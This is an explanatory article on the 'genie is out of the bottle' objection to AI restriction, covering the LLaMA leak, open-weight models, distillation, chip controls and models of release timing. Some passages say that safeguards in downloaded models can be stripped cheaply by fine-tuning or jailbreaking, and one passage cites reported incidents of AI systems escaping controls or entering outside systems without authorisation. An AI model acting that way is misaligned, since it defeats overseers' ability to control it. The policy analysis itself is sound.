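# The "genie is out of the bottle" objection to restricting AI, and the replies to it

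## What the objection claims

The "genie is out of the bottle" objection to restricting artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI has already spread so widely that laws and controls come too late, and will either change nothing or hurt the people they were meant to protect. Commentators have made this argument against proposals as different as a pause on training new models, a ban on students' use of chatbots, and a prohibition of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

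### From a company's servers to a laptop

Much of the objection's force comes from what happened in early 2023 to LLaMA (later spelled Llama), a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, built. A language model is a program that produces text. Its developer trains it by having computers work through an enormous quantity of text and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text well. Training takes a lot of computing power, but running the finished model, which is called inference, takes far less. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it.

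OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT were closed models. OpenAI kept the weights, and the public could use the models only through a website or a programming interface. The Decoder explained in its report on LLaMA that this let OpenAI control the applications and filter out violent or sexual content. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access.

Meta chose a middle course with LLaMA. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the company intended the model for authorised researchers only, but within weeks somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and it spread quickly. Fortune (2023) observed that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and use it for any purpose. Meta said it would still continue its open research practices.

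Stray copies matter less if running them takes a data centre. Simon Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described how people began running LLaMA on personal computers. Models of GPT-3's class usually needed several specialised processors at $8,000 or more apiece. Then a developer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It used 4-bit quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely. This reduced the smallest LLaMA, with seven billion weights, to 4 gigabytes. Willison ran it on a laptop one night and the next morning ran the 13-billion version, which Meta rated above GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Within days other enthusiasts had the small version running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist's computer, where it took about ten seconds to produce each word or piece of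 a word. LLaMA no longer had what Willison called a "thin layer of defence", the companies' limited ability to control what people did with such models.

LLaMA leaked against its developer's wishes, but other developers publish their weights on purpose. A model that anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) says the upgrade is free for "independent deployment". These models are too large for a laptop. Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, put Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights and 1.56 terabytes, some 390 times the size of the file that ran on the MacBook. Yet seven companies were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's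 own price. Moonshot's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, which restrains firms that have something to lose by breaking it, but hardly anyone else. For the largest models, then, "anyone can run it" now means that a well-equipped organisation can run the model in private, and anyone can rent it from a company other than the developer, which a regulator can find, unlike a laptop.

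Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other actors. Routes include leaks, deliberate publication, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies some of its abilities. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are mostly closed. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Meanwhile, someone whom OpenAI turns away can look for a substitute, another model good enough for the same task.

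### Four targets for a restriction

"Restricting AI" can mean controls on building a model, on releasing it, on using it, or on obtaining the chips.

Controls on building AI systems apply before there is anything to copy. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years. MeriTalk reported that companies could be forced to dissolve.

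Controls on release govern who gets a model's weights, and in what state. Meta's list of authorised researchers was a voluntary control of this kind, and so was Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Controls on use forbid certain people or purposes without withdrawing the model, as education departments did in 2023 when they barred students from generative AI. Chip controls apply earlier, to the hardware. Advanced chips are a chokepoint, a scarce input that the technology needs and a government can control. The Sanders bill would have the United States use export controls, among other tools, to keep superintelligence from being developed elsewhere.

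When LLaMA leaked, Meta lost control over who had the model and most of its control over how people used it, but the leak didn't give anyone the chips needed to train a successor.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection runs:

1. The capability is already widespread.
2. Nobody can recall what is already widespread.
3. A restriction that cannot recall a capability achieves nothing, or does harm.
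4. Therefore nobody should restrict AI.

The word "AI" appears only in the conclusion, and its meaning shifts over the course of the argument. If it means models whose weights are already public, the first two premises are hard to dispute, since no authority can delete a file from every disk in the world. But the conclusion then covers only those models, and a government can still restrict a model that a company has yet to train. If "AI" includes future systems, the conclusion is as broad as its proponents want, but the first premise is false, because a capability that does not exist yet is not widespread. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, and the presence of LLaMA on laptops does not rebut that proposal.

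A defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that new capabilities will spread as the old ones did, before any restriction can take hold. This forecast may well be true, but it needs evidence about how long capabilities take to spread, the supply of chips, and how well governments can enforce rules on a handful of large developers. People have made similar forecasts about human cloning and about gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily.

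The third premise wrongly assumes that a restriction is worthless unless it can take the capability back from everybody. Sophisticated attackers may well get round a restriction, but added cost or delay may be enough to stop opportunistic attackers, who act only if access is easy. The test also makes little sense for controls on building or on chips, which were never meant to take anything back.

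### Futility and self-defeat

The "or" in the third premise joins two separate claims. In the futility version, restricting AI will not change who has it or what they do with it. In the self-defeat version, restricting AI worsens the harm it is meant to prevent, for example by taking AI away from engineers who use it to find security holes before criminals do.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished these two forms of argument in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of how people have opposed social reform since the French Revolution. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture drawn from the book in progress, Hirschman (1988) named them futility and perversity. The futility thesis is that an attempted change affects only the surface of society and leaves its deeper structure as it was. The perversity thesis is that the attempt moves society in the opposite direction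 from the one intended. Hirschman's remaining category, jeopardy, covers the objection that a reform might work but would endanger some earlier achievement. Cass Sunstein, writing in The New York Review of Books, found both futility and perversity arguments in the American debate on gun control, where opponents argue that gun laws will have essentially no effect on deaths and also that they will increase violence.

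Hirschman thought it difficult to make both arguments about the same measure, and observed that different critics generally make them. In the AI debate, they often appear together. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the view that a blanket prohibition is "unenforceable and counterproductive" and would drive research underground or towards less trustworthy states. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because a law that nobody obeys cannot disarm anybody. It becomes consistent if the critic specifies that careful companies and defenders would comply while attackers and rival states would not. The restriction would then constrain only the first group, which could be worse than no restriction. That is a serious argument, but it requires evidence about both groups.

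The futility version of the objection holds only if about as much of the targeted harm would occur with the restriction as without it. The self-defeat version holds only if the restriction would increase that harm. The fact that nobody can recall released weights shows only that a restriction would not eliminate the harm, and many imperfect restrictions could still reduce it.

To prove futility, then, a critic has to show that both opportunistic and sophisticated attackers already have the capability or can get a good enough substitute. A restriction that keeps a capability from attackers for a year is not futile, because it changes who has the capability during that year. The critic also has to identify some harm from the restriction, because a law that doesn't stop attackers is harmless unless it wastes money or blocks something valuable. This is usually easy, but it turns the objection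 from a claim of impossibility into a weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

The claim that a restriction defeats itself requires more proof. The critic must show that the restriction takes something from defenders, that attackers keep it or lose less, and that the resulting harm exceeds whatever the restriction prevents. A plausible mechanism is not enough. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman recalled a memorandum on an American plan to collect child support directly from absent fathers' wages. The memorandum listed every conceivable way the plan might misfire, such as fathers taking jobs off the books or moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman noted that we learn very little about how common such reactions will be by imagining them, and that some of the benefit often remains even when a perverse effect is real.

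Placing an argument in one of Hirschman's categories does not refute it. The Mises Review fairly made this complaint about the book, adding that anyone who shares a reform's aims can hardly oppose it except by arguing that it will fail to achieve them. A later article, *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), accepts that evidence sometimes supports claims of futility and perversity, but finds that they are often speculation without evidence. Whether the objection to restricting AI is supported or speculative is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for chips and chatbots.

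### The phrase from 2023 to 2026

Willison had already used the phrase "the genie is out of the bottle" in a post of 11 March 2023, about a week after the leak. Willison listed ways people could misuse the technology, from spam and romance scams to automated radicalisation, and argued that since nobody was going to un-invent it, the priority should be finding constructive uses. Willison did not use the phrase to argue against regulation.

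By the end of that month people were using the phrase in response to a proposed restriction. On 29 March Reuters reported an open letter, backed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause in training systems more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. Dan Brickley replied the same day on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards. Brickley admitted to many worries but thought the genie was out, because the basics fitted into 60 lines of code and consumer laptops were running Llama. Brickley thought education and sensible guidelines seemed the better course. The laptops did not really bear on the letter, since they were running a model of GPT-3's class and the letter concerned models stronger than GPT-4, which nobody could run at home. Brickley's reply, written within weeks of the leak, already shifted between existing and future AI. Logan (2023) replied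 to Brickley that every industry's genie has been out of its bottle before anyone recognised the need for rules, and that this is the reason to consider regulating.

Many who use the phrase would agree with Logan. The law firm Katten's post *The AI Genie Is Not Going Back in the Bottle* responded to the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It argued that neither scientists nor markets would restrain themselves, so it turned to regulation. Ian Oppermann, then chief data scientist of the Australian state of New South Wales, wrote in *The AI genie is out of the bottle* (The Policymaker, 2023) that there was no chance of putting the genie back. He recommended regulation that targets harms and keeps a responsible human in charge of important decisions. He did reject blanket bans on students' use of AI, because students would find workarounds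 and those outside the ban would gain an advantage. Writers like these use the phrase to mean that nobody can un-invent AI, which is compatible with most kinds of restriction.

By 2026 the dispute had moved to systems that did not yet exist. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, amid growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control. In support of the American bill, Sanders's office cited recent incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered outside systems without authorisation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in an essay, quoted in Gizmodo's coverage of the bill, that the way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence was to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it." Zuckerberg was recommending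 the diffusion that Brickley, in 2023, had treated as a fact regulators must live with.

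## The case that restriction comes too late

People who hold the futility version often accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that governments can no longer do much about who has it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes AI development as too widely distributed for any single regulator to control and says that "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented." An August 2026 article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, makes the narrower claim that export controls can buy time but cannot determine which country leads in AI while open-weight releases and developer networks carry innovation to every continent. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* goes furthest, calling any attempt to stop superintelligence "futile" and adding that if governments outlaw it, only outlaws will have it.

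The sources differ more in their conclusions than in their rhetoric. The Institute's essay favours controls on the most dangerous uses of AI, and the Just Security article still supports export controls on chipmaking equipment. Only Mindplex rejects restriction outright. All of them rely on the true premise that capabilities spread, but this happens by several routes, none of which gets round every kind of restriction.

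### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable it by closing an account or switching off a server. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that copies are on public repositories such as Hugging Face and on torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers. A company can run its copy in a data centre with no internet connection, where regulators have little chance of identifying the model.

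Searching for known files wouldn't work for long either, because users change them. They fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), compress it, or use its outputs to train another. Tom's Hardware notes that after enough of these changes, it becomes hard to say where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, contrasts models with telecoms equipment, which inspectors can find and remove. A model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products that don't disclose its origin.

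A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but this safeguard is stored in the model's weights, so users who download the weights can remove it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that users can bypass the refusals by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means tricking it with carefully worded prompts. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing.

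Once a model is published, its developer can no longer control its use with measures such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Publication also gets around chip controls aimed at training, because recipients only have to run the model. A rule that binds the developer before publication can still work if the developer is somewhere the rule applies.

A government can still get closed models withdrawn. According to the Australian Institute's essay, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. The essay cites this as evidence that restriction is futile, because Anthropic noted that rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials. That is a fair point about substitutes, but the government did get the models withdrawn, which would have been impossible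 if their weights had been public.

Even some technology companies that oppose restrictions on open weights accept that publication is irreversible. Their open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### Leaks, distillation and rediscovery

Theft and leaks spread models that a developer meant to keep. LLaMA is the best-known case, and in January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a model that the company had shared for early access. Theft by states is a bigger worry. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee on China, alleged a state-backed campaign to extract and steal American AI technology. A legal limit on release does little against people who are already breaking the law, though better security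 might help. A government that steals a model may well keep it to itself, so that one more actor has it but the general public does not. A ban on building a model would also prevent its theft.

Distillation requires a great many answers from the stronger model, but not the theft of its weights. It therefore avoids controls on the release of weights. It also partly avoids chip controls, because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. Blocking it is difficult because the requests look like those of ordinary customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that finding such requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", although he thought that laboratories could do better by sharing information.

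How much distillation helps Chinese developers is disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 Anthropic statement that it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. However, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was becoming less important as training methods changed. If Ball and Lambert are right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers less than American officials hope, which supports the futility version of the objection. Either way, distillation requires access to the stronger model, so outsiders cannot use it to copy a model that a laboratory keeps entirely in-house.

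Published methods let others rebuild what a developer withholds. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and held back the full version for fear of misuse, but it published a paper describing how the model worked. That August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replica, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full version in November. Controls on a developer's release of its model do not prevent this, because someone else owns the replica. Restricting the publication of research might have worked in 2019, but the basic methods have now been public for years.

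Secrecy about methods doesn't prevent independent discovery. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through problems at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and an account of its training. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly what it looks like when it works, spares a competitor a lot of wasted effort.

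Falling costs make all of these routes easier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls about 180-fold in five years. A licensing law that applies above a fixed amount of computing power would then miss increasingly capable models each year, and a government that kept lowering the threshold would end up licensing universities and small firms. This route is the hardest to close because it needs no leak or careless developer. But it is slower than downloading a model, and it makes older capabilities cheaper while the leading developers move on to new ones.

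### Rivals will build it anyway

The futility version also holds that if one country forbids a system, another will build it, so the first country gives up its own and has to live with the system anyway. The usual example is China's response to American chip controls. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips turned to open models built on "good enough" technology, and a gap of up to five years shrank to a few months. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds that chip controls are poorly suited to limiting what China learns by running cheap open models in its factories and logistics networks.

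The argument works only if rivals are both able and willing to build what others restrict. Amodei claims that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the matter, but the claim is specific enough to test. As for willingness, Uren notes reports that Beijing is considering its own restrictions on exporting new open-weight models. He suspects that the Chinese government will not be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Rivals don't always want a technology that their competitors forbid, particularly when it endangers them too. The argument is strongest against a ban by one country alone, and much weaker against one that the main developers' governments all adopt.

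### Bostrom's conjecture and Grove's rule

A general belief that technology cannot be stopped underlies these particular routes. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's careful version of it, the "technology completion conjecture", and paraphrases it as the claim that if something is doable, "eventually somebody will do it." In full, the conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

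Andy Grove, who led the chipmaker Intel, was blunter in 1998: "Whatever can be done, will be done." He argued that if established companies hold back, newcomers will step in, and if regulation holds back one industry, a new, unregulated one will do the work. He concluded that stopping technological change was "not an option". The scholar David Karpf, who quotes Grove in an essay on technological inevitability, objects that such claims move the argument from "if" to "when", so that nobody has to explain why the technology is desirable.

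The conjecture doesn't specify when a capability will arrive. Suppose it would arrive at time T without a restriction and at T + d with it. The conjecture says only that the capability arrives at some point, which is true whether d is a week or a century. The futility version requires d to be close to zero, or at least too short for anyone to make use of, and nothing in the conjecture supports that. One of Sandberg's examples is Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, about 170 years later, even though Sandberg notes that the manufacturing precision of Babbage's day would probably have sufficed.

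The conjecture also doesn't specify who gets a capability first, how many people get it, or in what order capabilities arrive. Sandberg considers the order very important. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, he argues, they could have prevented the pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He sees the conjecture as a reason to develop protective technologies early and delay dangerous ones. He even thinks the possibility of world-ending inventions is a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true, although he is pessimistic about bans on technologies that people can develop cheaply and secretly.

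Grove's rule is relevant to timing because it implies that newcomers quickly replace whoever holds back. But they can do this only if they have the money, equipment and staff, and the rule is no evidence that they will.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed version of the futility argument without appealing to inevitability. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, in that its effects may be enormous but will come gradually, through institutions that people control. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy for measures that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights.

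Their first objection is that governments could not enforce such measures. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training one is small for a state or a rich company, so enforcement would take unprecedented international coordination. Malicious actors would ignore the licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, and the measures would become draconian.

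They also argue that nonproliferation leaves society brittle. If a country's safety depends on only a few companies having a capability, a single leak, or an adversary that learns to train its own model, removes that protection all at once, and the country has had less reason to build any other defence. Concentration is also a weakness because a flaw in one model affects every product that relies on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

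Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the model. Against AI-assisted bioterrorism, for instance, they would rely on the defences that already work against any bioterrorism, such as limits on access to dangerous materials and equipment, which remain effective after a model leaks.

The point about brittleness should worry anyone who proposes restriction as the only safeguard. It is a weaker objection to restriction combined with other safeguards, since delay can give a society time to become resilient. That time might matter if, as Amodei fears, capable models could help attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. The claim that restriction is infeasible also rests heavily on cost, but a government that can afford a training run may still be unable to buy the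 chips for it, and the fall in costs that Narayanan and Kapoor describe takes years. They would reply that a society that expects restriction to fail eventually should start on its defences now, and they are surely right about that.

### The 2026 debate over Chinese open-weight models

Kimi K3, a cheap and very capable model, turned these arguments into a policy dispute in Washington in July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had drafted or considered several measures the year before, and that the model's success had revived interest in them:

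- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office could issue an advisory that would discourage American companies from using the models.
- The president could order that American companies may host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach.
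- The Commerce Department could use its powers over domestic supply chains to target the models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had killed all of these in 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The reported reasons for inaction were economic and diplomatic. Officials don't appear to have dropped the measures because they thought them impossible.

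The administration next tried to separate open models from how some developers had built them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described officials defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of covert, industrial-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. A voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models before release then left out open models. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the question of Chinese open models as "far from resolved".

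Industry objected mainly on grounds of competition. The open letter of 24 July warned against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, and argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August, including OpenAI, which signed late. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

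Chinese commentators have argued that restrictions would be futile. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, as saying that restrictions would be hard to enforce because Chinese AI does not depend entirely on American computing and American companies benefit from the models. The analyst Ma Jihua called the models' adoption a natural market choice. Both have an obvious national interest in the answer. They are probably right that a ban on American use would not halt Chinese research, but the ban's purpose is to limit American dependence on Chinese models, and it should be judged by whether it does that.

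The House committees' report of 20 November shows how much Airbnb and DoorDash depend on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers or has a commercial agreement with them.

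Unlike proponents of the futility version, the chairmen saw irrevocability as a reason for restriction. They recalled that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment after years of unheeded warnings, and they argued for acting before AI models become as deeply embedded. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring an inventory of AI components, and building American open-weight alternatives, none of which requires recalling models already released.

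A general ban would be much harder. Blocking the developers' own websites and apps would be the easy part. Tom's Hardware expects individuals to get round a block with a virtual private network, which disguises where a user is, but considers restrictions on app stores and payments effective. The government could also enforce a ban on cloud companies that host the models, since they must know who their customers are. For companies that run the models themselves, it would need a legal test for when a modified model still counts as Chinese, and some way to inspect private data centres. An Entity List designation would not obviously provide either. The list restricts sales to the firms on it, and DoorDash can go on running a file it has already downloaded without selling DeepSeek anything. A ban may also face a constitutional obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*,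 Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as protected speech.

Companies would have a strong incentive to evade a ban. Tom's Hardware puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $0.87 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Still, large public companies have lawyers and auditors, and most would probably obey. Whether a ban is futile therefore depends on its purpose, because it could reduce commercial dependence a good deal while doing almost nothing about criminals. The House report itself cites breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in which, according to public accounts, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American rule on business software would not have stopped that attacker.

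### Models already released and models still to come

The case comes close to proving that no government can take a model whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3, away from people determined to keep it. A policy that depends on doing so will fail. Governments can still influence what law-abiding organisations do with such a model, which matters for some purposes but hardly at all for others.

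The case is much weaker for later models. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, the incentives to get it are strong, and many parties are involved. Bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, or when there is a single point of decision. Running a copy of a released model closely matches the conditions for failure. Training a new frontier model is a mixed case, because the incentives are very strong but the work takes huge numbers of advanced chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints, and only there.

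Several of the routes also depend on someone's decision. Developers choose to publish open weights, and distillation works because a developer sells access to the stronger model. Anyone who forecasts that the next generation will spread like the last has to assume that companies and governments will keep making the same choices, even as the models become more dangerous. Moonshot cannot take back Kimi K3, but it can decide, perhaps along with the Chinese government, whether to let people download its next major model.

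## The case that restriction backfires

People who argue that restriction backfires agree that it can change who has AI. But they think it keeps AI from the wrong people, because it binds those who obey the law or can't get around it, and the worst attackers are seldom among them. By late 2026, they could cite a mathematical model of the problem and two much-discussed incidents.

### Three mechanisms

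If a developer withholds a model from everyone, attackers may get it or an equivalent sooner than defenders do, and attacks may become more likely to succeed. A state agency or an organised criminal group can steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or switch to a foreign equivalent. A small hospital's security staff won't break a licence, and they may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model themselves.

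Demand may also move to models that nobody supervises. When a closed model becomes unavailable or refuses too many requests, some of its users will download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can see them. Most of these users are harmless, but the closed model's developer can no longer notice the few who aren't.

Finally, restriction may help foreign rivals gain users and become more competitive. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make this argument most forcefully in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They suggest that American chip controls pushed China into building cheaper, self-sufficient AI and then giving it away. They add that if the United States cuts foreigners off from the models themselves, every other government will learn that depending on American AI is risky. They still want the United States to govern AI more firmly at home, while keeping its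 models open to the world.

The mechanisms involve different harms. A restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks backfires if attacks increase. Losing customers to a Chinese developer is a separate harm, which a government might accept to keep a hacking tool from criminals. That loss makes the restriction self-defeating only if the government's aim was to protect an American lead.

### Commey's model of who has to wait

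Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, worked out the argument about speed mathematically. A laboratory must decide how to release an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. If it restricts access, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for an adequate substitute however they can. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λS per year for the sophisticated attackers and λD per year for the defenders, so the chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the search has lasted. The baseline rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, which gives about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

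Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they gain the capability at a faster rate than defenders (λS > λD). Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, the total for a group with rate λ is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ, so the faster group gets more. At the baseline, where ρ is 0.35, attackers get about 2.09 discounted years of use and defenders about 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the laboratory released the model immediately.

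Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how likely each is to have found a substitute already. After a year of restriction at the baseline rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having found one, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to what defenders can do. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. With an attacker rate of 0.2 and a defender rate of 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'. It can also reverse when attackers are faster, if the model is several times more useful for attack than for defence.

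The condition λS > λD therefore falls well short of proving that restriction backfires. At Commey's own baseline, restriction still keeps the capability from sophisticated attackers for about a year on average. Whether that year is worth the defenders' longer wait depends on how much damage the attackers would have done and how much of it the defenders would have prevented. Release also gives opportunistic attackers nearly all of the capability, since they have hardly any other way to get it, whereas even modest obstacles may stop them.

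In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives a threshold for λS, the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. The case for broad release gets stronger as λS rises, and there may be a threshold above which release is better than control. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible damage is bad enough, no such threshold exists, and control is better at any λS.

The objection is much stronger when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding a model then denies that state nothing and may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey shows that restriction is justified in that case only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the harm to defenders and other users. This test is hard to meet for a restriction aimed only at that state.

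### A head start for selected defenders

A laboratory can try to avoid the problem by giving the model to selected defenders first and to the public later. The head start helps only if these defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which they deploy protection and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that they get there first is

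μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would beat the attackers if the race had no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

For example, if the window is one year, the deployment rate is 2.5 and the attacker rate is 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. The fraction is 2.5 / 3.45, or about 0.725, and the bracket is about 0.968, so the defenders' chance is about 0.70.

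Now suppose the deployment rate is 0.5 and the attacker rate is 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. The fraction falls to 0.5 / 4.5, or about 0.111, and the bracket is about 0.989, so the defenders' chance is about 0.11. A longer window would hardly help, because even an unlimited one would raise their chance only to one in nine.

A developer that announces a year's head start has therefore told the public very little about how much protection to expect. Deployment here means working protection, so an uninstalled patch doesn't count. Commey recommends tying head starts to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. The formula also describes a single representative deployment. It leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and what happens to everyone the laboratory did not choose.

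### Four policies compared

Commey then scores four release policies on social welfare, which includes the general benefits of access and the harm from attacks. The scores are negative because the harms and losses outweigh the benefits, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Score at the baseline | Share of 2,048 points where it scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
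| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

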